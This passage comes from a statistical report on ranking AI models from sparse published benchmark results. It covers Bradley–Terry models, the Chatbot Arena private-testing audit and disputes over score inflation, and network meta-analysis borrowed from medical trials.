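This theory has two limits when used to rank AI models from published results. It describes what happens as the number of models grows and leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't give an error margin for seven models. It also takes the graph as given and assumes that match results are independent. As Fang and colleagues point out, the usual assumption implies that the choice of which objects to compare does not depend on their strength. Developers who publish only flattering comparisons violate this assumption, even if the resulting graph is connected.

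Xu and colleagues used real comparisons to test how sparse graphs affect rankings. They ranked 45 language models, which form 990 possible pairs, using a panel of 18 models as judges, some of which were also being ranked. They kept a random connected subset of the pairs and spread the same total number of comparisons evenly over it. They then refitted the ranking and correlated it with the ranking from the full design. Because the total stayed fixed, the differences reflect how the comparisons were distributed across pairs.

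| Pairs kept | Share of all pairs | Rank correlation with full design |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 4.4% | 0.613 |
| 88 | 8.9% | 0.817 |
| 132 | 13.3% | 0.858 |
| 220 | 22.2% | 0.815 |
| 264 | 26.7% | 0.909 |
| 440 | 44.4% | 0.887 |

Connecting 45 models takes at least 44 lines, and with only 44 there is exactly one path between each pair. The ranking from this minimal graph only loosely resembles the ranking from the full graph. Doubling the number of lines recovers much of the lost similarity, but further gains are small and irregular. The dips at 22.2% and 44.4% suggest that which pairs are kept also matters.

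The full design itself produces only an estimate, so these correlations measure stability, not accuracy. The subsets were also random, unlike developers' choices. Published safety results tend to produce highly imbalanced graphs and graphs with little overlap, both of which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Seven models in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, has two tables that suit this check. Both cover the same seven models and show which benchmarks each developer reported, but not the scores. One table lists nine capability benchmarks, and the other lists nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to elicit harmful answers.

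| Model | Capability results (of 9) | Safety and responsible-AI results (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

If each row is a single test, the number of results per model is enough to establish that six of the models are connected on capability. Two models with eight results out of nine must share at least seven tests, and a model with three results must share at least two with each of them. Grok 4.1 has no capability results, so it isn't connected to any other model. But one row combines MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, which are different tests, and another accepts either of two versions of GPQA. An analyst would need to know exactly which tests Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large took before connecting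 them to other models.

The safety table has too few results to rank the seven models. Four of them have no results. GPT-5.2's only result is on StrongREJECT, and no other model in the table has a StrongREJECT result, so it doesn't link GPT-5.2 to any other model. That leaves Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large, which can share at most one test because Mistral has only one result. The graph therefore has at most one line and at least six separate parts. Even if every reported score were accurate, any order of the seven models would fit the table equally well, except perhaps for the order of Claude and Mistral.

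The blanks don't mean that developers skipped safety testing, and some of the missing links exist in public, outside the table.

Elsewhere, the AI Index report includes results from an outside test, AA-Omniscience, which measures how often models make up answers. Artificial Analysis ran it on 26 models, including three of the seven. Their hallucination rates were 87% for Llama 4 Maverick, 84% for Mistral's model and 82% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If hallucination counts as a safety topic, as it does for SimpleQA in the table, this test links three models that the developers' own reports leave unconnected.

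Grok 4.1's empty column is also misleading. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports safety tests on abuse, concerning tendencies and dangerous capabilities. According to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* (2025), Grok 4.1 had a 0% success rate as an attacker on MakeMeSay, a manipulation test that is one of the nine in the table. The card also has results on tests outside the nine. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives Grok 4.1's deception rates on the MASK benchmark as 0.49 with extended reasoning and 0.46 without, compared with 0.43 for Grok 4. Those figures allow a comparison with Grok 4, but not with any of the other six models.

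*A Safety Report*, by an outside team from Fudan University and three other institutions, provides another link between models because it tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and others on the same safety benchmarks, including StrongREJECT. GPT-5.2 had an average safe rate of 91.59%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 88.06%.

Adding these results one at a time shows how much they help connect the models. The last column assumes that Claude's and Mistral's results are on the tests that would connect the most models.

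| Evidence | Models it joins | Fewest possible parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index safety table | Claude and Mistral, at most | 6 |
| Plus AA-Omniscience | DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral | 4 |
| Plus Grok 4.1 on MakeMeSay | Grok and Claude or Mistral, at most | 3 |
| Plus *A Safety Report* | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 remain cut off from the other five in these results.

xAI's newer disclosures don't close the gap, because they concern newer models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that is among the AI Index's nine, but a score for Grok 4.5 can't fill a cell that belongs to Grok 4.1. The choice of tests also changes between versions. For cyber capabilities, the Grok 4.5 card uses CyberGym and HackerBench, while xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model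 Card* has CyberGym, CVE-Bench and SecureCodeReview. CyberGym links these two versions to each other, and would link them to a rival only if someone had run it on the rival under similar conditions.

Running one common test on all seven models would connect the table. A single new result could also join the last two parts, but every comparison between them would then depend on that result. Some of those comparisons would also link tests of resisting attacks to tests of avoiding made-up answers, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other.

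## Ranking from head-to-head comparisons

Evaluators can also compare two models without a scored test, by giving both the same prompt and asking a person which answer is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, ranks models this way. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes measure which answers people prefer, not how safe the models are. But the ranking method works for any head-to-head result, including which of two models better resisted an attack.

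Head-to-head records have gaps too, because many pairs of models are never compared. A model's share of wins is therefore a poor basis for a ranking, much like the available-case average. Winning 70% of comparisons against weak opponents may take less ability than winning half against strong ones.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model allows for the strength of opponents. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the chance of a win at

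P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose three new models, unrelated to those in the invented score table, have these results: A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. The ranking model predicts that A beats C 2.25/3.25 = 69% of the time, even if the two are never compared directly.

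Ability is the logarithm of strength, so A leads B by 0.41 and C by 0.81. Leaderboards usually convert these numbers to a scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On that scale, A leads B by about 70 points. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of games, and a 10-point lead 51.4%.

To estimate the strengths, the analyst writes down how probable the observed results would be under any given set of them. This quantity is the likelihood. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and pᵢⱼ is the model's chance that i beats j, then

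likelihood = product over all pairs of pᵢⱼ^wᵢⱼ × (1 − pᵢⱼ)^wⱼᵢ

If A beat B in 60 of 100 games, that record is about 7.5 times as probable when A's chance of winning each game is 60% as when it is 50%. The best fit is the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

### Fitting the model step by step

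When a finite best fit exists (the previous section gives the condition), a simple rule that Zermelo used in 1929 will find it:

new πᵢ = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of games between i and j. The rule raises a model's strength if the model has won more often than the current strengths predict, and lowers it if the model has won less often.

Suppose A beat B 60–40, B beat C 60–40, and A and C never met. A has 60 wins, B has 100 and C has 40.

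1. Set all three strengths to 1.
2. Apply the rule to each model. A gets 60 / (100/2) = 1.2, B gets 100 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1, and C gets 40 / (100/2) = 0.8.
3. Divide all three by B's strength, since only the ratios matter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | A | B | C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 60% |
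| 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Limit | 1.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 69% |

Chatbot Arena first used Elo, which adjusts two ratings after each game, so its ratings depend on the order of the games. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, reported in its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the new ratings were much more stable.

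### When uneven pairing does no harm

Suppose A and B play 1,000 games while the other two pairs play 100 each, and the true chances are the 60%, 60% and 69% that the model predicts. Apart from luck, the fitted strengths are the same as they would be under an even schedule, because every pair's results are consistent with the same three strengths. The extra games only make the comparison of A and B more precise. The theorem by Han and colleagues in the previous section gives the corresponding guarantee for large, very uneven schedules.

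This holds only if the model is right and nobody chooses pairs based on earlier results. Such choices can bias the estimates even when the full record is public. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and an evaluator runs one game, then a second only if X lost the first. X's record is 1–0 half the time, 1–1 a quarter of the time and 0–2 a quarter of the time, so its average share of wins is 62.5% rather than 50%.

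Since that evaluator's rule depends only on visible results, the unplayed games are missing at random, and in a sensible design the bias fades as games accumulate. Deleting some of X's losses would be worse, because that bias would not fade. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves that its estimates converge under adaptive pairing like the evaluator's, provided the procedure sometimes picks a pair at random. It also cites a warning by the education researcher Tom Bramley that adaptive pairing makes rankings look more reliable than they are.

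### When the schedule decides the order

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, which could happen if each model is good at something different. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, because the Bradley–Terry model always puts competitors in a single order. As Fang and colleagues explain, n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate win chances, and Bradley–Terry describes them with only n − 1 free numbers. For 243 models, that means 242 numbers for 29,403 pairs.

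If each pair plays 100 games, every model wins 100 of its 200 games and all three tie. If A and B play 1,000 games and the other pairs still play 100 each, A wins 640 of its 1,100 games, B wins 460 of 1,100 and C wins 100 of 200. The fitted abilities are then about +0.17 for A, 0 for C and −0.17 for B.

| Pair | Games | Actual result | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1,000 | A wins 60% | A wins 59% |
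| B against C | 100 | B wins 60% | B wins 46% |
| C against A | 100 | C wins 60% | C wins 46% |

The fit closely matches the results for the pair with the most games but predicts the wrong winner for the other two pairs. If B and C had played the 1,000 games instead, the order would have been B, A, C. If C and A had played them, it would have been C, B, A. Whoever sets the schedule therefore determines which model ranks first, even though every result is genuine.

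The analyst can detect this by comparing fitted and actual win rates for each pair, as in the table. Giving every pair equal total weight would restore the three-way tie, but it would not show which model is best, because in a cycle the best model depends on the opponent.

### An audit of Chatbot Arena

Real leaderboards can break both conditions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million battles (the site's term for head-to-head votes) covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several authors work at Cohere, an AI company that has its own models on the site, as the paper discloses.

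The released records leave out private tests, in which a provider enters an unreleased model under a code name. To find these tests, researchers for *The Leaderboard Illusion* collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. They traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for image inputs. A provider could see how its variants scored and leave the weaker ones unpublished. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second.

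Asking a model for its name is an imperfect way to identify its maker. Some experimental systems belonging to the leaderboard's own operators said they were ChatGPT. But most of the main Meta variants repeatedly named Meta or Llama, so the broad finding doesn't depend on a few odd answers. The team never saw the private scores, so nobody outside can calculate how much Meta gained.

### Why the best of several variants scores too high

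A measured score is the true score plus some luck, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked. If a provider enters N identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score, luck alone explains why that copy scored higher than the others.

Singh and colleagues prove that this always inflates the average published score. Let F(x) be the chance that one copy scores x or less. The chance that all N copies do so is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, F(x)ᴺ, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x. The average gain is the area between the two curves:

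average gain = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx

The gain depends mostly on how many votes each copy receives. If the opponents are evenly matched and their strengths are known, a score has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. With normally distributed errors, the average inflation is as follows.

| Identical copies | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
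| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The best measured score will be about 42 points above the family's average. About 38 of those points come from the provider finding a better variant, and about 4 come from luck.

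The 4 points of luck make the ranking unfair in the sense defined earlier, because they come from choosing which result to publish. The 38 real points don't make it unfair, provided that the public gets the variant that earned the score. They can still give some companies an unfair advantage over competitors that don't know they can test many variants.

### How large the effect is

The two sides give very different figures for the benefit of private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing only 10 variants, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

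The operators, now a company called Arena, replied that the simulation had nothing to do with their site. In its public response, Arena put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. The note also says the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model, although the paper's current text describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit.

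Arena is right about the mixing. For the best of 20 normally distributed scores to average 50 points above the mean, their standard deviation must be about 27 points. Luck produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences. Arena's 11 points, which is close to the 14 in the table above, is the better estimate of inflation from luck alone at that number of votes, but it does not measure the whole advantage of choosing among variants.

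Singh and colleagues also ran tests on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and luck can easily produce a 17-point gap between scores that uncertain. But a provider can still exploit that luck by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck alone and probably includes a real difference.

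Even an 11-point bonus can change a model's rank when scores are close. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, shows scores for the top ten models, fitted to votes released in July 2025. The first model leads by 26 points, so an 11-point bonus for the second would not change the winner. But the fourth to eighth models are within about 8 points of one another, and the same bonus would lift the eighth to fourth.

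Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. In the July 2025 data, the fourth-placed model, OpenAI's o3, could be as high as second or at least as low as ninth. These ranges help readers avoid overinterpreting small leads. They allow for luck in the votes, though, and not for a provider's choice of which variant to publish. (How many hidden variants a lead can withstand is a question for a later section.)

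### Unequal sampling and removed models

The audit also found that some models appeared far more often than others. In the team's sample, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the most frequently shown model from Reka, a smaller company.

These figures are peaks, so they exaggerate the usual difference. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025 and is for GPT-4.5, whose full name includes the previous day's date. Providers with more models also have more chances of an unusually high daily figure, which is the best-of-N problem again. Arena says it shows new and leading models more often to improve the user experience and the accuracy of the rankings.

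If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, extra battles would mainly make a model's score more precise. They also give its provider more user prompts, which may help in training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that such data can help with prompts of this kind without improving general knowledge.

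The two sides report different shares of the data going to open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's current text puts the share at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that publish only their weights (the numbers learned in training). The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

Removing models can also distort the ranking. A retired model's past battles stay in the fit, but it gets no votes on newer prompts, and the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, although the site's code listed only 47 models as retired. Some turnover is unavoidable because companies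 withdraw old models.

A simulation in the paper shows how this can change the order. Four models play 1,000 battles mostly on one task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. An even mix of the two would give B 55%, but if D retires after the first phase, the record mainly reflects D's bad matchups. D's early retirement lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C. As in the cycle, a single strength per model can't describe the results, so the schedule affects the order. The simulation doesn't measure how far removals changed Arena's real rankings.

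The site's own method paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), proposed a way to choose pairs that would spread votes more usefully. It picks a pair with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where v is the estimated variance of the pair's win rate and n is its number of votes so far. This is the expected drop in uncertainty from one more vote. If two pairs have the same v, a pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up as a pair with 100. Singh and colleagues recommended using this rule and saw no evidence that the site did.

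### What Arena changed, and what remains disputed

Arena adopted some of the recommendations. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has listed retired models publicly since June 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has also given less weight in the fit to battles that appear more often since July 2025. If the weights are applied pair by pair, this would restore the three-way tie in the cycle example. The reweighting also widens confidence intervals and produces more ties.

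This reweighting can correct for too many votes on one pair, but it can't supply votes for pairs that were never compared, show how a retired model would handle new prompts, or recover the score of a withdrawn variant. Arena therefore goes too far when it claims in its 2026 policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after its public release. New votes dilute the luck in the original score. If a model's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and it then gets 2,000 new ones, pooling all the votes leaves the score about 8 points too high. Counting only the new votes would remove this inflation. Arena first proposed requiring 2,000 new votes when more than 10 variants were tested in parallel. The tag now covers every privately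 tested model that is later released, but the policy requires only "enough" votes.

Under a newer rule, a provider that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the ranked model is identical to the public one.

Arena and its critics still disagree about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that helped a few preferred providers, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena replies that its rules have been public since March 2024, that anyone may test variants if there is capacity, and that large labs test more because they build more models. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier wording was unclear.

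Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing the score of every variant and never letting a provider withdraw one. They also suggested limiting private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy adopts neither recommendation. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish and publish the score, but a provider can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them.

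Outsiders may also have less data than Arena once promised. In its 2025 policy, Arena said it would share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year, but its 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data". Even with all those votes, outsiders could not work out the scores of variants that never reached the leaderboard.

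## Combining direct and indirect comparisons by network meta-analysis

A doctor may need to rank a dozen treatments, but most clinical trials compare only a few, often one drug and a placebo. Network meta-analysis estimates the difference between every pair of treatments by combining direct comparisons, made within a trial, with indirect ones, made through treatments that the trials share. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only wins and losses, it also uses the size and standard error of each difference, which makes it a natural candidate for ranking AI models from tables of test scores.

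*Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook on reviewing medical evidence, gives an example with four treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding: hysterectomy, Mirena (a hormone-releasing coil), and first- and second-generation surgery on the lining of the womb. Trials had compared four of the six possible pairs. Network meta-analysis provided estimates for the other two, including hysterectomy versus Mirena.

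The network meta-analysis also made some of the other comparisons more precise. In direct trials, the odds of being dissatisfied after a year were 2.84 times as high with Mirena as with first-generation surgery, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 15.87. Adding the indirect evidence changed the odds ratio to 0.88, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.84. The new point estimate favors Mirena instead of surgery and is much more precise, but its reliability depends heavily on whether the indirect evidence is sound.

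### The random-effects model

Suppose trial i compares treatments j and k and finds a difference yᵢ in favour of j, with sampling variance vᵢ (the square of its standard error). The standard model, which Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, also use, has three parts:

yᵢ ~ N(δᵢ, vᵢ)

δᵢ ~ N(d(j, k), τ²)

d(j, k) = d(j, b) − d(k, b)

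N(m, s²) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². In the first line, the observed difference equals the true difference in that trial, δᵢ, plus chance error. In the second, the true difference varies between trials around an average, d(j, k), with standard deviation τ. The true difference might be larger in trials with younger patients, for example. Setting τ to zero gives the simpler fixed-effect model.

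The third line is the consistency equation, which sets the effect of j over k equal to the effect of j over a base treatment b minus the effect of k over b. The effects relative to b therefore determine all the other comparisons. For example, Trinquart and colleagues estimated the effects of 12 antidepressants relative to placebo, which determined all 66 comparisons between the drugs.

The model describes differences between treatments because they carry over between trials better than raw outcomes do. Davies and Galla (2022) explain in *Network Meta-Analysis* that a trial with older patients will probably record more deaths under every treatment, but the better treatment is still likely to have fewer. Similarly, a hard test lowers every AI model's score. The additive fit from the first section is a fixed-effect network meta-analysis that gives every score equal weight.

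Chaimani and colleagues warn against pooling each treatment's results across trials and then comparing the pools, because this loses the benefit of randomising patients within each trial. The available-case average has the same flaw when used to compare AI models.

### An example with three AI models

Take three AI models, A, B and C, unrelated to those in the invented table, and three tests that share a scale. On the first test, A beats C by 8 points. On the second, B beats C by 5. Each difference has a standard error of 2. With C as the base, the indirect estimate of A's lead over B is

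8 − 5 = 3, with standard error √(2² + 2²) = 2.83

On the third test, A and B meet directly and B wins by 1 point, so A's lead is −1, again with a standard error of 2. To combine the two estimates, the analyst weights each by one over its variance, which is 1/8 for the indirect estimate and 1/4 for the direct one:

(3 × 1/8 − 1 × 1/4) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 0.33

The standard error of this pooled estimate is 1/√(1/8 + 1/4) = 1.63. A is slightly ahead, by much less than the standard error.

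The direct test has two-thirds of the weight, and the route through C has one-third. Davies and colleagues show how to calculate these shares in larger networks, where many routes can connect two models. The shares help an analyst trace how a doubtful result affects the pooled estimate. If A's developer had inflated A's lead over C by 3 points, the pooled estimate would be 1 point too high, and correcting it would put B ahead.

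So far the example has assumed that τ is zero. If the true gap between two models varied between tests with a standard deviation of 3 points, each difference would have a standard error of √(4 + 9) = 3.6, and the standard error of the pooled estimate would rise from 1.63 to 2.9. With only one test per pair, we can't distinguish this variation from a conflict between direct and indirect evidence. Analysts commonly assume that τ is the same for every pair, which lets them apply an estimate of τ from pairs with many trials to pairs with few.

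### Transitivity

Transitivity is the assumption that we can compare A with B indirectly, using comparisons of A with C and B with C. Chaimani and colleagues illustrate it with trials of dietary advice, some comparing a dietitian with a doctor and others comparing a dietitian with a nurse. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in the first group of trials and monthly in the second, the dietitian treatment would differ between the groups, and subtracting one result from the other to compare doctors with nurses could be misleading.

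Differences in a model's settings can cause the same problem. Suppose C could use tools in its test against B but not in its test against A, and tools added 4 points to its score. Without tools, C would have lost to B by 9 points instead of 5. The indirect estimate of A's lead over B would then be 8 − 9 = −1, which matches the direct result, so one unrecorded setting could explain the whole disagreement.

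Transitivity also requires that treatments be missing from a trial for reasons unrelated to their effects. As with the additive fit, missing results don't bias the comparison if they depend only on a test's difficulty. But if A's developer withholds results from tests on which A does unusually badly relative to C, the remaining tests exaggerate A's lead over C.

Terminology for the assumptions of network meta-analysis varies. Ades (2024), in *Twenty years of network meta analysis*, lists homogeneity, similarity and consistency as the three usually named, with transitivity as a later fourth. Davies and Galla describe transitivity as an assumption built into the model and consistency as its visible result in the data, where direct and indirect estimates agree.

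### Testing whether the evidence agrees

In the example, the indirect estimate is 3 and the direct one is −1, a difference of 4 points with a standard error of √(8 + 4) = 3.46 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 10.8. If the two sources truly agreed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). *Path-Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta-Analysis* (2025) illustrates inconsistency with a similar reversal, in which a chain of comparisons favours one treatment and the direct comparison favours the other, but when standard errors are as large as in our example, a reversal can easily be due to chance.

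In larger networks, analysts often use node-splitting. For each pair with direct evidence, they set that evidence aside, estimate the difference from the rest of the network, and compare this indirect estimate with the direct one.

Such tests often miss real disagreements when there are few results. If the true disagreement in the example were 4 points, a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about 21% of the time. The disagreement would have to be nearly 10 points, larger than any difference between the three models, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

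In the bleeding trials, comparing second-generation surgery directly with Mirena gives an odds ratio for dissatisfaction of 1.35, while comparing them indirectly through first-generation surgery gives 0.82/2.84 = 0.29. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost five, yet a test based on the published confidence intervals gives p ≈ 0.14. The interval for that factor runs from about 0.6 to 37, so the data are compatible with both agreement and an enormous conflict. Chaimani and colleagues advise reviewers to look at these intervals, because a non-significant test is not evidence that the direct and indirect estimates agree.

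In a star-shaped network, every evaluation compares C with just one other model, so there is no direct comparison of A and B against which to check the indirect one. The antidepressant network has this shape, with placebo at the centre. A set of AI results would have it too if each developer compared its new model only with the same popular rival. The comparison graph would be connected and the estimates might be precise, but no one could detect a failure of transitivity from the data.

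### The chance of each rank

Network meta-analyses often report rank probabilities, the chances that each treatment ranks first, second and so on. Software draws many sets of plausible effects from the fitted model, ranks the treatments in each set, and counts how often each treatment takes each place. In the example with three AI models, A has about a 58% chance of being best, B has about 42%, and C has almost none. Before the direct test, A's chance was about 86%.

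These are the rank probabilities for the bleeding treatments, with a summary called SUCRA calculated from them.

| Treatment | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hysterectomy | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Second-generation surgery | 1% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 0.47 |
| Mirena | 4% | 40% | 19% | 37% | 0.37 |
| First-generation surgery | 0% | 9% | 35% | 56% | 0.18 |

SUCRA stands for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". If F(r) is the chance that a treatment ranks r-th or better among N treatments, then

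SUCRA = [F(1) + F(2) + … + F(N − 1)] / (N − 1)

For Mirena, this is (0.04 + 0.44 + 0.63)/3 = 0.37. SUCRA is 1 for a treatment certain to be first and 0 for one certain to be last. It also equals the average chance that a treatment beats each of the others.

Mirena is more likely than second-generation surgery to be the best treatment (4% against 1%) and much more likely to be the worst (37% against 7%). An imprecise estimate spreads a treatment's probability towards both ends of the ranking. In a hypothetical case with three AI models, X and Y have taken many tests, Z has taken few, and their errors are independent.

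| Model | Estimate | Standard error | Chance of being best | Chance of being worst | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 1 | 49% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Y | 79 | 1 | 15% | 34% | 0.40 |
| Z | 78 | 6 | 36% | 55% | 0.40 |

Z has the lowest estimate, but its chance of being best is more than twice Y's. These probabilities are correct given the estimates and errors, but most of Z's 36% comes from the uncertainty in its estimate, so it shouldn't be read as evidence of quality. SUCRA reduces this problem but still puts Z level with Y.

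Davies and Galla (2020), in *Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis*, found the same pattern in simulations of four equally good treatments, where each should have had a 25% chance of every rank. In one network, one treatment appeared in all 21 trials, and the others in 15, five and one. The analysis overstated the least-studied treatment's chances of ranking first and last, and understated its chances of ranking second and third. For the most-studied treatment, the errors were reversed. The estimated effects showed no such trend.

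In these simulations, SUCRA's errors were about a tenth as large as those of the rank probabilities, because errors at the top and bottom cancelled out. When the treatments differed in quality, the cancellation was incomplete, and SUCRA's errors grew as the number of trials per treatment became more uneven. More trials alone did not help. This is a reason to test the least-tested AI models first, and to publish estimates with their intervals next to any rank probabilities.

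### Tests as trials, models as treatments

To apply the method to AI, an analyst can count each model in a fixed setting as a treatment, and each test that one evaluator runs under common conditions as a trial. Each filled cell of the score table is then a trial arm, which in medicine means a group that receives one treatment.

A graph that connects only the models doesn't show which comparisons came from the same test. *The bipartite structure of treatment-trial networks reveals the flow of information* (Davies, 2025) addresses this problem for medical trials by drawing trials as a second kind of point and joining each trial to the treatments it included. For seven psoriasis treatments in nine trials, this graph has 28 lines, one for each trial arm. The ordinary graph has 13 lines and doesn't show which ones came from trials with more than two arms.

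This distinction matters more in AI, where one test may include dozens of models. A test of 20 models adds 190 lines to the ordinary graph, one for each pair of models, but only 20 to the two-sided graph, one for each model. Because all 190 differences come from the same 20 scores, treating them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

The two-sided graph also shows where we could detect conflicts between tests. Differences between models within a single test are always consistent with one another, so only a loop that passes through several tests can reveal a conflict. In the invented table of four models, the only such loop runs through A, B and C, so the data provide no check on D's position.

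AI tests have one advantage over clinical trials, which is that all the models can answer exactly the same questions, whereas randomisation only makes groups of patients similar on average. But nobody assigns models to tests at random. Nobody assigns treatments to trials at random either, which is why Chaimani and colleagues class indirect comparisons as observational evidence. The problem is worse in AI because developers can see a score before deciding whether to publish it.

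The analogy is even weaker for the tests. The bleeding trials all measured how satisfied patients were with their treatment. AI tests measure different things, such as whether a model can write code or refuse a dangerous request. The random-effects model treats them as random draws from one population of tests, so d(j, k) is the average gap across that population. Nobody has defined such a population for AI, and a new batch of coding tests could shift the average even if no AI model changed.

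Some evidence suggests that comparisons carry over between similar tasks. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms on randomly generated and clinically meaningful tasks from two hospital datasets. Agreement between the rankings ranged from 76% to 92%. This is encouraging for related tasks in one field, but the consistency equation requires the sizes of the differences to carry over, not only their order. A separate network for each kind of ability is therefore easier to defend than one network for everything.

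Reporters also use different settings. For example, the two conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B came from different software, so they belong to separate trials. A developer's report that copies its rivals' scores from elsewhere combines results from more than one trial, and differences between the copied scores and the developer's own may mostly reflect differences in test conditions.

Finally, the usual calculation assumes that the errors in a trial's arms are independent, but models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the same 400 questions correctly, so each score has a standard error of 2 points. The usual formula gives the difference between them a standard error of 2.83 points, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct value is 2 points and the formula understates the precision.

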